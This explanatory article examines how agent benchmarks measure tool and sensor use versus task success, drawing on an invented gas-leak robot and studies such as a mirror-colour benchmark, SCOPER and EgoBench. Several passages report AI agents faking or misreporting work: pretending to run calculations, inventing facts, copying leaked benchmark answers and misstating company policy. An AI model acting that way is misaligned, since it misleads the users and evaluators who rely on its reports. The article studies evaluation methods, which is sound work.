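# Process Metrics and Outcome Metrics in Agent Benchmarks: When Heavy Tool or Sensor Use Does Not Predict Success

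## What agent benchmarks measure, and why the path is recorded as well as the result

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of deciding whether an AI agent has completed each one. An agent here is an AI model that works in steps. It takes an action or calls a tool, receives the result, and then chooses its next step. The tasks may be physical, such as finding an object in a simulated kitchen, or digital, such as fixing a bug or changing a customer's flight. Software called a harness gives the model its tools, returns results to it, and records what happens.

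Most benchmarks report one main number, the share of attempts that succeed. Many designers also use the record of each attempt to measure how often the agent consulted a camera, a search engine or a test suite, and in what order. These process metrics often don't rise and fall with the success rate, because an agent can take the right measurement every time and still make the wrong choice.

### A robot, a gas detector and six valves

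In an invented task, a wheeled robot must close the one leaking valve among six in a plant room. Cameras can't see the gas, but the robot carries a gas detector. At each step, the model that steers the robot receives a camera image and picks one action: drive to a valve, switch on the detector, close the valve in front of it, or stop. If it switches on the detector at valve 4, the harness returns a reading, such as 140 parts per million. A reading is the information a sensor or tool returns when the agent consults it. The model receives the reading before it picks its next action. This cycle of receiving information and acting is called the agent loop.

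An episode is one attempt, from the first image to the stop or the time limit. A trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent saw and did during the episode. An outcome metric measures the final result, here whether the leaking valve is shut, regardless of what the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A process metric measures what happened on the way, and the evaluator computes it from the trajectory. Examples are whether the robot took a reading at valve 4, whether it did so before closing anything, and how many steps it took. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues for reporting both kinds of metric together, since two agents that solve the same task may differ widely in cost, retries and risk.

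Suppose the robot plays four episodes, with the leak at valve 4 each time.

| Episode | Readings taken | Valve closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All six: 140 at valve 4, under 5 elsewhere | 4 | Success |
| B | None | 4 | Success |
| C | None | 1 | Failure |
| D | All six: 140 at valve 4, under 5 elsewhere | 2 | Failure |

The success rate is 50%. A and B both count as successes, although B was a guess with a one in six chance of being right. C and D both count as failures, although in C the robot never used its detector, and in D it had the correct reading but closed a different valve. Whoever has to repair this robot needs to know which failure is more common, because a firmer instruction to use the detector might prevent failures like C but not failures like D. The robot also used its detector in 50% of episodes, but the two rates don't show whether the episodes with readings were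 the ones that succeeded.

### What a success rate leaves out

Episode B has a close counterpart in embodied question answering, where an agent moves through a simulated house and then answers questions about what lay along the way. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a model that takes both images and text through 200 such episodes. It never reached its target, travelled about a metre on average and got stuck in 172 episodes. It still answered 45.5% of 800 multiple-choice questions correctly, a score that does not reveal how little it moved. The same model scored 45.4% without images. Giving it the relevant images from a replay of the proper route raised accuracy to 57.4%, so the route held useful evidence that the agent had not collected.

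The evidence from coding agents is less clear-cut. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs, and an agent's patch passes if the project's tests pass. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs as "Lucky Passes", which involved blind retries, repeated breakage, missing checks or work in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The word "lucky" doesn't fit some of these runs well, because an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass has at least used the tests, unlike the guesser in episode B. The line between lucky and solid runs is also a cut-off on a composite score that the researchers designed. The difference between models is harder to dismiss. Agents can earn the same marks by working in very different ways, and some models owe more of their marks to the worse ways.

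*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed episodes from twelve models. In 21% of them, which resemble episode D, the agent ran a check that printed the violated requirement but then made no edit across its four submissions. In another 5%, which resemble episode C, the agent never ran the decisive check.

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) is a set of ten kitchen tasks in which a robot has to search, inspect or experiment before it can know what to do. The best of six frontier models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in only 24% of episodes. The researchers found that the agents often committed to a decision before they had seen the evidence they needed. They had to go through whole episodes to learn this, because a low success rate could equally result from missing evidence, wrong decisions, clumsy execution or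 damage done along the way.

### The case for evaluating the process

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with a small experiment, makes the most direct argument for scoring the path. It focuses on agents in medicine, finance, law and similar fields. Such an agent may skip a required check, recall a stale fact from memory or pretend to have run a calculation, yet reach a correct answer and still receive full credit for accuracy. In the next case, the stale fact may be wrong, but nobody can see the difference from outside until someone is harmed, and without a record of the process nobody can trace which component failed.

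Their remedy is a compliance checklist, a list of yes/no questions about how the work should be done. A human expert writes the checklist alongside the task and its answer. A language model judge then reads the whole trajectory and answers each question. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, with all questions weighted equally or with more weight on those about riskier steps.

To test whether this would work, Gritta and colleagues wrote 99 checklist items for 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants. They wrote 34 more for five new tasks whose answers could not have leaked onto the internet. Three OpenAI models, now well behind the frontier, attempted the questions and tasks with search, a browser, a code interpreter and other tools. The scores below use the weighted version, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It agreed with human annotators on more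 than 95% of items.

| Model | Compliance, GAIA | Correct, GAIA | Compliance, new tasks | Correct, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 53.3% | 79.8 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 33.3% | 79.6 | 60% |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 40.0% | 39.7 | 40% |

On GAIA, o3-mini got six answers right and GPT-4.1-mini got five, although o3-mini's process was far worse. The study is much too small to estimate how closely process and outcome are related, but it does show that a judge can apply such a checklist to trajectories hundreds of thousands of words long.

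One of the new tasks, more instructive than the averages, asked how many points drivers older than 28 had scored in a Formula 1 race. The agent first had to identify the race from a remark Kimi Räikkönen made at the previous one. The checklist had twelve items. o3-mini scored 25. It skipped the race calendar, made up the next race and simulated the use of a code interpreter. GPT-4.1 got the right answer and scored 84. Its only lapse was adding up the points itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest score of the three, 97, but got the answer wrong. It searched and opened pages as the protocol required, then made a mistake on the checklist item for identifying the drivers old enough to count.

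Nine of those twelve items concern whether the agent used a suitable tool, and three concern whether it drew the right fact from what the tool returned. Gritta and colleagues also chose to penalise lapses in tool use more than lapses in reasoning. As a result, GPT-4.1 lost sixteen points for a shortcut that did not affect its answer, while GPT-4.1-mini lost three for the mistake that ruined its answer. This weighting may suit an auditor who must know that staff followed procedure, but it is almost useless for judging whether an agent understood its sources.

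Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make a broader case that does not depend on any particular score. By log they mean the trajectory together with the instructions that preceded it and the grading that followed. They argue that people who rely on a benchmark infer a capability from the score, practical usefulness from the capability, and safe deployment from the usefulness. Any of these inferences can be wrong without this being detectable from the pass rate.

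The first threat is to internal validity, meaning that the score misstates what the agent can do. Web agents have found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Scores can also be too low, as when a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of one model's performance. The second threat is to external validity, meaning that the capability is real but does not carry over to practical use. For example, project maintainers would decline to merge half of the patches that pass SWE-bench. The third threat concerns safety, because a customer-service agent that overcharges someone by more than double and one that politely gives up each count as one failure.

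Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated passenger under a written company policy. They read the logs and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an answer key that broke the policy the agent had been told to follow. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five of its attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. There is a little uncertainty about which tasks are faulty, since an earlier manual review by Amazon agreed with theirs on 41 of the 50, but the original score would be wrong under any plausible list.

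An agent can also reach the correct result while breaking rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that between 27% and 78% of reported successes on the same benchmark's airline and retail tasks, depending on the model and the domain, concealed a violation, such as a statement about policy that the policy did not support. A GPT-5 judge identified the violations, and a single violation disqualified an episode, so the exact shares depend on the judge and on the strictness of the rules.

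### The case for grading only the result

However, Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer did not foresee. For example, the robot in the plant room might take one reading at the door, follow the rising concentration and close valve 4 after visiting two valves. It would lose points on a checklist that requires six readings, even though it completed the task efficiently.

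This happens in published benchmarks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them, partly because some graders accepted only one expected sequence of calls. *DynSTEER* (2026) describes the same problem in trajectory evaluators that rely on a single reference path. A check on the result can also depend on the route the agent took. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that annotators who reviewed the grading scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, found no undeserved passes but agreed on 34 undeserved failures. In one of these, the agent had completed the task with typed commands, but the script expected mouse clicks.

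Better references reduce the problem. Sahoo and colleagues merge at least five passing runs of a task into one branching map of successful routes, and an agent may follow any of them. An agent that takes a new route still scores badly.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that a success that depended on a quirk of the test will not carry over to another setting. They are answering the view that only the result matters, on which the owner of the plant wants the leak stopped and does not care how. Their argument seems right for the guess in episode B, which fails as soon as the leak moves. It is weaker when the episodes are so numerous and varied that guessing cannot work, and there a plain success rate is a better measure than its critics acknowledge.

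*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether process scores add anything once the evaluator knows the visible result and the cost. It used 1,255 trajectories in which agents wrote tests for unfixed software bugs. Judge models rated the quality of the work, and the researchers checked whether the ratings helped predict a hidden result: whether the test would respond to the true fix and to nothing else. Four smaller judges did not clearly improve the predictions. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, added 0.050 on a scale of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight simple counts, including files read, searches made and tests run, provided most of that gain, and the judge added only 0.020 beyond them. The agents were small models, and stronger ones may behave differently, but these results suggest trying the counts before paying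 for an elaborate process judge.

The two camps largely agree that the agent's path should be recorded, and much of their disagreement is about whether process metrics should count towards the score. Anthropic advises evaluators to grade the product, but also to read the trajectories, because a failure may come from an error in the grading. Its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 95% after staff fixed the grading and made the harness less restrictive.

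### Looking, understanding and acting

Deciding what to compute from the record is harder. The robot has to obtain a reading from the gas detector, take the right fact from it (the leak is at valve 4), and use that fact to choose which valve to close. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. In episode D, the robot may have misread the figure, lost track of it by the sixth valve, or identified the leaking valve but driven to the wrong place. Neither the table above nor any count of how often the robot used its detector can distinguish these failures.

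An agent can complete the first step far more reliably than the rest. In *DiagChain* (2026), where agents reconstruct the course of a cyberattack, one Llama 4 model came across 72% of the relevant evidence but cited only 34% of it in the steps of its reconstruction. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent must learn its own body colour from a mirror. One model looked in the mirror in every episode but chose the right target in only 57% of them.

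Most process metrics nonetheless measure only the first step, largely because it is easier to count. Each consultation is logged in the trajectory with a time and a returned value, so a short script can count them. An evaluator has to infer understanding from what the agent states or does next, and a correct statement or choice may have come from somewhere else, as in episode B.

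## Recording whether, how often and when a sensor or tool is consulted

A script can count consultations only if the harness has recorded enough about each one. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for writing rules about trajectories, keeps four items per call: the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the step number. For the robot in the plant room, one entry might be "detector, valve 4, 140 parts per million, step 9". The clock time is also worth recording where a sensor responds slowly, as is an error status, which distinguishes a failed call from one that found nothing.

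The log also needs the true state of the world at each step, because a correct reading can go out of date. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes 870 household tasks for simulated robots, and in 60 of them something changes partway through, such as a washed bowl becoming dirty again or an object moving. An agent that inspected the bowl before it became dirty again took a correct reading, but that reading is now out of date.

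In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) recommends keeping the prompts along with the calls, outputs and outcomes. The prompt is the best evidence of what input the model had when it chose an action.

Tool-call counts can be wrong because of simple logging mistakes. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes a training library that logs elapsed seconds under the name "tool_calls". The study's own counter was first placed inside the function that runs an agent's program, but the grader used the same function, so the grader's runs were counted as the agent's. After the counter was moved to the two places where the agent itself makes calls, it recorded 788 calls under one interface and none under the other. The study treats the zero as real because the time spent in tools was also exactly zero and the number of turns was at its minimum.

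A returned value can also be matched to the wrong call. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of trajectories from agents that develop scientific ideas, call IDs are unique only within a batch, and 723 trajectories reuse them. A script that matches results to calls by ID across a whole trajectory would mix them up without raising an error. In the plant room example, it might assign the value 140 to valve 2.

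### Four events behind one word

"The agent consulted the detector" can describe four different events. The counts below are invented and cover 100 episodes of the valve task with the leak at valve 4.

| Event | In the valve task | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a call | The model outputs "switch on the detector" at valve 4 | 96 |
| The call ran without error | The detector switches on and responds | 91 |
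| The answer-bearing content came back | The response is a concentration, not "warming up" | 70 |
| The content was in view at the decision | The figure is still in the model's input when it chooses a valve | 58 |

An evaluator could report a consultation rate of 96% or of 58% from the same episodes, and neither figure would be a miscount.

In SCOPER, making a call, having it carried out and getting useful information from it are separate events. The model receives only a message that the call has finished, even when the simulator rejected it, so a script that reads these messages cannot distinguish rejected calls from executed ones. In one type of task, the agent must inspect a cupboard and then leave it open or closed depending on what is inside. Wei and colleagues credit the inspection only if the agent received a view clear enough to judge the contents, so calling the right tool but getting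 a blocked view does not count.

The last gap comes from limited memory. In SCOPER's basic set-up, the model receives at most the latest 32 images, and a single scan or drive can return eight. Four more of these actions can therefore remove the picture of the cupboard's contents from the model's input. The list of past requests stays, so the model would still have a record of requesting the picture after the picture itself is gone.

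The third event is the best basis for a consultation rate, because a reading that never arrived cannot inform a decision. The fourth event is less suitable because it depends on how the harness handles memory as well as on what the agent did, but it is worth reporting separately, especially in long episodes.

### Passive exposure and deliberate calls

The robot has to switch on its gas detector, but its camera returns an image at every step whether or not the model requests one, so it is hard to define what counts as consulting the camera. In the mirror benchmark, Ziliotto and colleagues count an episode as a consultation if the mirror is visible at any step before the decision, so an agent can meet that condition by turning round.

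It is better to log deliberate calls separately from passive exposure, because a deliberate call uses a step and shows that the model chose to look, while passive exposure shows only that the information was available. Counting only deliberate calls would miss cases such as a robot in SCOPER that drives through a kitchen, receives images along the route and may notice a running tap without asking for anything. The log should also follow a stated rule for what counts as visible, such as a minimum size in the image and no obstruction.

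### The consultation rate

For each episode, let *r* be the step at which the relevant reading first comes back, and *d* the step of the final decision, or the last step if the agent never decides. Then:

**consultation rate = (episodes with a reading and *r* < *d*) ÷ (episodes in which the task required the reading)**

A low rate identifies an agent that does not look. A high rate rules that problem out and little else.

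*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) shows that comparing two agents by how often they call a tool can mislead. The benchmark has 750 questions that require a tool and 250 that don't. On the first set, Llama-3.1-8B made a working call in 79% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 71%, but Llama called the tool and used the result properly in 47% of cases, against 65% for Qwen. Llama also called a tool on 98% of the questions that needed none, so its higher call rate seems to reflect habit more than judgement about when a tool is needed. This is a reason to exclude tasks that need no tool or sensor from the denominator and to report unnecessary calls on those tasks separately.

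The denominator matters just as much for failures after the call. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the returned result in 30% of all questions that required a tool, but in 38% of those where it had made a call. The first figure measures how common the failure is overall, and the second how likely it is once the tool has returned a result. Both are legitimate, but readers need to know which one is reported before they can compare it with other results.

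Benchmarks also need a rule for episodes that crash or time out. Wei and colleagues keep episodes that use up their step budget, because running out of steps is the agent's own failure, and record infrastructure errors separately. Dropping every unfinished episode would make an agent that gets lost look better than it is.

Longer episodes can inflate the share of runs in which an agent consults a sensor at least once. Suppose a wandering robot has a 5% chance at each step of catching the relevant object on camera by accident. If the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *T* steps is 1 − 0.95^*T*, which is 40% after ten steps and 95% after sixty. A lost agent that wanders until the time limit can therefore have a higher consultation rate than a competent one that finishes early. The same problem affects comparisons between conditions with different time limits.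 SCOPER, for example, allows three times as many calls when agents must point at objects instead of naming them.

The simplest remedy is to count only the readings each agent obtains within the same fixed number of steps. Another is to run a random agent for equally long episodes and measure how often it "consults" the sensor. The second check seems close to essential for passive exposure.

### Call counts and time in view

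**mean call count = (calls to the sensor or tool in all episodes) ÷ (episodes)**

The call count measures effort and cost but not how much the agent learned, since ten identical calls may all return the same result.

*SceneActBench* (2026), in which agents write code to act on 3D scenes, includes three runs that differ in how often the agent rendered the scene to check its work. In one run, it made four checks, found every movable object and stopped at step 19. In another, it made none and got the directions wrong. In the third, it made thirteen checks, ran into twelve tool errors, and was still going at the 80-step limit, having found no movable objects. The researchers chose these runs because they were easy to read, so the runs can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is.

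In SCOPER's basic set-up, every failed episode ended because the agent either stopped too early or ran out of calls, and about a third of failed episodes contained at least three identical calls in a row. Failure can thus occur with very few calls or very many. A histogram of calls per episode, split by success, shows this pattern, which an average would hide.

Evaluators also often average over calls when they mean to describe episodes. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) defines a tool use success rate as the share of all calls that name an existing tool and run successfully. This is a sensible measure of how reliably calls execute, but not of how often an agent gets what it needs. Suppose a robot makes a single detector call in each of nine episodes and every call fails, then makes 41 calls in a tenth episode and every call works. Its success rate over calls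 is 41 out of 50, or 82%, but it obtained a reading in only 10% of its episodes.

Duration of exposure is the equivalent count for a sensor that is always on:

**duration of exposure = number of steps before *d* at which the relevant content is in view**

Dividing by the number of steps before *d* gives the share of the episode. Unlike a consultation rate, this can distinguish a glimpse from a long look. But it does not measure attention, so a stuck robot can score very highly by facing the right object for a hundred steps. The measure is even weaker for text. A search result usually stays in the model's input until the harness removes it, so the duration mostly reflects the harness's memory settings.

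### Whether the reading came first

A reading taken after the robot has closed a valve can't have informed the choice. Let *a* be the step at which the model chose the first action that the reading should have informed:

**consultation order = (episodes with *r* < *a*) ÷ (episodes that contain both the reading and the action)**

Evaluators should compare the reading with a particular action *a*, rather than with the final decision. If a consultation is defined as a reading before the final decision, every consultation will precede that decision by definition. A robot that closes valve 1, takes its readings and then closes valve 4 has consulted the detector before its final choice but after its first one. Such premature actions should be counted separately. Perfect order does not guarantee success, because the robot in episode D took all six readings before it closed the wrong valve.

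Log order can be misleading when an agent sends several calls at once, and messages in *IdeaTrail* contain 3.27 calls on average. If the robot's model sends "switch on the detector" and "close valve 4" in the same message, the log may list the reading first, but the model chose both actions before it received the reading. The evaluator should compare the step when the reading came back with the step when the model sent the action.

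An episode without a reading has no order to record, and scripts handle this case badly. *ARCHER* (2026), a study of small language models that use a calculator, defines tool precision as the number of appropriate calls divided by the number of calls made, or by 1 if there were none. A model that made no calls therefore scores 0, the same as one whose calls were all inappropriate, even if the problem needed no calculator and making no calls was the right choice.

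The opposite error is just as easy to make. One of Elkoussy and Perez's example rules is that every search must eventually lead to a citation. A trajectory with no searches satisfies this rule because it contains nothing that could break it, so a second rule should require at least one search. Wei and colleagues report any metric with a zero denominator as unavailable, which is the right default. For order, it helps to report three shares that add up to 100%: reading first, action first, and no usable pair.

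A single order figure also doesn't measure how an agent spreads its looking over an episode. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) plots this for agents in a grid game, where they must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. Each agent sees a 5×5 window without using energy. It can also spend energy to SCAN, which widens the view for one step, or to MEASURE, which reveals hidden cells nearby. The plot shows how often each model chose SCAN, MEASURE or INTERACT, the action that opens doors and triggers tiles, at each of the first 200 steps.

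The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini scanned and measured far more than the others. It won 34% of games on the 6×6 grid, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 48% and 50%. With fifty games per grid size, the gap to 48% is seven games, which is weak evidence that the extra sensing did harm. Still, the heaviest early user of the sensors was clearly not the most successful agent. Sensing could plausibly have hurt GPT-5 mini by draining energy, since low energy makes moves fail more often. But its wins were the quickest, at 23 steps on average against 31 to 43, so the readings may have helped it find short routes in the games it won.

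The fifth model, Qwen3-235B, hardly used either sensor and won 2% of its games on that grid. Across all five models, more sensing was not consistently associated with more or less success.

The free window makes SCAN counts harder to interpret. The outer ring of the grid is always wall, which leaves 4×4 usable cells on the smallest grid, and an agent near the middle can see all of them without scanning. A low SCAN count there may mean only that the agent had little to gain from scanning. MEASURE counts don't have this problem, because the free window does not reveal the hidden cells.

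Such a plot can keep finished games in the denominator, which makes every curve fall as games end, or drop them, which leaves only the slow and failing games on the right-hand side. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka partly avoid this problem with a second set of plots, which line up the games at the moment the agent reaches a given number of keys and follow the next ten steps. Sensing generally declines as the agents collect more keys, which suggests that they look less once they know the map.

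### Coverage of a required set of calls

Many tasks need several readings, and an evaluator may want to know how many of them the agent obtained. If *R* is the set of required calls for a task and *C* the set the agent made:

**coverage = (calls in both *R* and *C*) ÷ (calls in *R*)**

There are three common ways to combine coverage of required calls into one number for a benchmark: pooling the calls from all tasks, averaging the coverage of each task, and taking the share of tasks with full coverage. If the agent makes all eight required calls in one task and neither of the two in another, pooling gives 80% and the other two methods give 50%. Pooling gives more weight to tasks with many required calls.

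*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses both the pooled figure and the share with full coverage. An agent watches a short first-person video, talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to query and update a database. For example, a customer with ten dollars might want two bottles of the drink in their left hand, or one if they can't afford two. Human annotators listed the tool calls that each of the 1,590 tasks requires.

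MicroAcc is the share of required calls, pooled across tasks, that the agent made. Tool-set success is the share of tasks in which the agent made every required call. Result success is the share of tasks in which the final database is correct, and joint success is the share that meet both conditions. The table shows percentage scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eight models. In the static mode, the agent receives the whole request at once. In the easy and hard modes, the customer reveals it gradually, and in the hard mode the customer is also impatient and tends to make irrelevant remarks.

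| Mode | MicroAcc | Tool-set success | Result success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 71.35 | 47.08 | 40.86 | 36.21 |
| Hard | 66.01 | 40.84 | 30.92 | 27.03 |
| Static | 66.43 | 43.82 | 52.65 | 41.60 |

In the hard mode, Gemini made every required call in 40.84% of tasks, but a third of those tasks still ended with the wrong database. In the static mode, only about 5% of the tasks with every required call ended that way. The required calls include the changes the customer wanted, so in the failed tasks the agent probably also made changes nobody had asked for.

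The static mode has the reverse problem. A fifth of the correct databases came from runs that lacked at least one required call. Some of these agents may have guessed, and others may have found the same fact with a different lookup tool. Both kinds of run fail on joint success, which Liu and colleagues treat as the main score. For someone who cares about the customer's order, it is more useful to start with result success and then read the runs where the two scores disagree.

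Full coverage is also easier to reach by calling everything. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, cap each run at 200 calls, and report tool precision:

**tool precision = (calls in both *R* and *C*, summed over tasks) ÷ (all calls made, including repeats)**

Gemini's precision was 8.40%, meaning that about one in twelve of its calls was required, and no model reached 9%. Exploring a database takes calls that no annotator would list, so low precision isn't necessarily a fault, but it makes high coverage on EgoBench poor evidence that an agent knew what to look up. Across the eight models, the researchers found no direct link between the number of calls and success. All these scores cover only completed runs, which could favour a model whose hardest runs were missing.

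SCOPER takes its required actions from a teacher, a scripted program with access to the simulator's full state. Its coverage includes actions such as placing and closing as well as looking, counts only actions the simulator confirms, and is averaged over episodes. Wei and colleagues warn that it can penalise equally valid solutions, and use it only for reference.

The warning is about agents that did well but scored too low. The scores below, in per cent, show that coverage can also be high for agents that did badly.

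| Model | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48.5 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 47.0 | 21.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 45.4 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra with black images | 41.5 | 6.1 |

Among the three models in the middle, the order by coverage is the reverse of the order by success. The differences in coverage are small, but an evaluator who had only that column would pick the least successful of the three. In the last row, GPT-6 Astra could see nothing but still carried out 41.5% of the teacher's actions, because the instruction names many of the steps and the agent can refer to objects by name in this mode. It could not learn from the instruction which dishes were dirty or whether the tap was running, and it succeeded in only 6.1% of episodes.

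## A worked case: agents that look in the mirror and still choose wrongly

Coverage is hard to interpret when a task needs many calls, because an agent can make most of them and still lack the one fact that matters. In the mirror benchmark by Ziliotto and colleagues, the agent needs only one reading, the colour of its own body, before making one choice. The researchers also published enough detail to work out roughly where each model failed.

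### The room, the robot and the three cubes

The benchmark runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A robot stands in a room with a mirror and three cubes of different colours, one of which matches the robot's body. The robot has to go to the matching cube and select it. Its camera doesn't show its own body, so it has to find its reflection first. An agent that selects a cube at random is right one time in three.

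A model that takes images and text steers the robot. At each step it receives the current camera image, its position, the number of steps left and the text it wrote at the previous step. It replies with a short form that includes its reasoning, its next action and its guess at its own body colour, which may be "unknown". It can move forward or back, turn 30 degrees left or right, or output "done", which ends the episode and selects a cube. The prompt tells it to use the mirror, to stand within one step of the cube it selects, and to keep exploring if it is uncertain. The agent fails if it has not output "done" after 100 steps.

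There are five conditions.

| Condition | What is different |
|---|---|
| E1 | Nothing: the mirror is present and the prompt is truthful |
| E2 | The room has no mirror |
| E3 | The prompt opens by telling the robot that it is a colour it is not |
| E4 | One to six other robots move around the room, so the agent must work out which reflection is its own |
| E5 | Other robots and loose cubes partly hide the reflection, and the agent reports its colour instead of selecting a cube |

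Ziliotto and colleagues tested eight models, running each for 21 episodes per condition (seven runs on each of three random seeds), for a total of 840 episodes. This total matches the run-count table at the end of their paper.

### Five metrics and the results with a plain mirror

The researchers score each episode 0 or 1 on each of these metrics and report the average.

| Metric | The episode scores 1 if |
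|---|---|
| Task success accuracy (TSA) | the agent selects the cube that matches its body or, in E5, gives the right colour at the end |
| Mirror consultation rate (MCR) | the mirror evidence is in view at least once before "done" |
| Mirror-then-action temporal ordering (MTATO) | the mirror evidence is in view before "done"; failed episodes are left out |
| Correct attribution at least once (CAAL) | the agent names its true colour at least once before "done" |
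| Confabulation rate (CR) | the agent names a colour before the mirror evidence first comes into view, or without it ever coming into view |

MCR measures passive exposure, not deliberate looking. The published E1 results are below, ordered by success.

| Model | TSA | MCR | MTATO | CAAL | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
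| Gemma4 26B | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Gemma4 26B has perfect scores on both mirror metrics but only ties for third place on success. Ministral 3 14B had the mirror in view in 86% of its episodes and had a perfect MTATO, but succeeded in 10% of episodes. Qwen 3.6 Plus shares the lowest consultation rate in the table but has the second-highest success rate. Ranking these models by MCR would put Gemma4 26B first and Qwen joint last.

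The confabulation rate does not predict success any better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour too early more often than any other model, yet it also succeeded most often.

### An order metric that leaves out the failures

MTATO looks like a measure of whether the agent looked before it acted. Its definition makes it something else:

**MTATO = (successful episodes with the mirror in view) ÷ (successful episodes)**

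An evaluator who wants to know whether agents used the mirror needs the conversion rate, which is the share of episodes that succeed among those in which the agent obtained the reading:

**conversion rate = (successful episodes with the mirror in view) ÷ (episodes with the mirror in view)**

MTATO and the conversion rate have the same numerator, but MTATO's denominator excludes every episode in which the agent looked at the mirror and then chose wrongly, so those failures don't lower MTATO. Suppose two agents look every time, but one always selects the right cube while the other selects at random. Both have an MTATO of 1.00, but their conversion rates are 100% and about 33%.

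Ministral's perfect MTATO is computed from only two episodes, because the metric counts only successes and Ministral failed the other 19. In E3, where the prompt contains a false colour, all eight models have an MTATO of 1.00, although only a third of their episodes succeeded.

MTATO is MCR computed on the successful episodes, because a view of the mirror counts towards MCR only if it comes before "done". It therefore doesn't measure order either. An order metric would need to compare the mirror view with an action earlier than "done", such as the first move towards a cube.

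A low MTATO is still informative because it shows that some successes apparently did not depend on the mirror. Gemma4 31B has an MTATO of 0.58, which means that five of its twelve successes came without the mirror in view. Ziliotto and colleagues say they restrict the metric to successful episodes because they wanted to know whether mirror evidence preceded a correct decision. They say a dash marks models with no successes, but their table shows 0.00 for Ministral in E2 and E5, where it had none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also has 0.00 in E2, but it succeeded eleven times, never with a mirror in view.

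### The same results as counts

With 21 episodes per cell, each published rate corresponds to a whole number of episodes. For Gemma4 31B, a TSA of 0.57 is 12 successes, and an MCR of 0.71 is 15 episodes with the mirror in view. An MTATO of 0.58 means that 7 of the 12 successes were among those 15 episodes, so the other 5 must have come from the 6 episodes without the mirror in view. The standard errors that Ziliotto and colleagues report also fit these counts.

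The table below applies the same steps to every model in E1. The counts are recalculated from the published rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Right, mirror in view | Right, mirror not in view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 12 of 15 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 of 21 | no episodes |
| Gemma4 31B | 7 of 15 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 2 |
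| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 16 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 of 16 | 2 of 5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 of 18 | 0 of 3 |
| All models | 75 of 140 | 14 of 28 |

Across all models, agents succeeded in 54% of the episodes in which the mirror came into view and 50% of those in which it didn't. Gemma4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had higher success rates when the mirror didn't come into view. The conversion rate, in the middle column, ranges from 11% for Ministral to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varies far more than the consultation rate.

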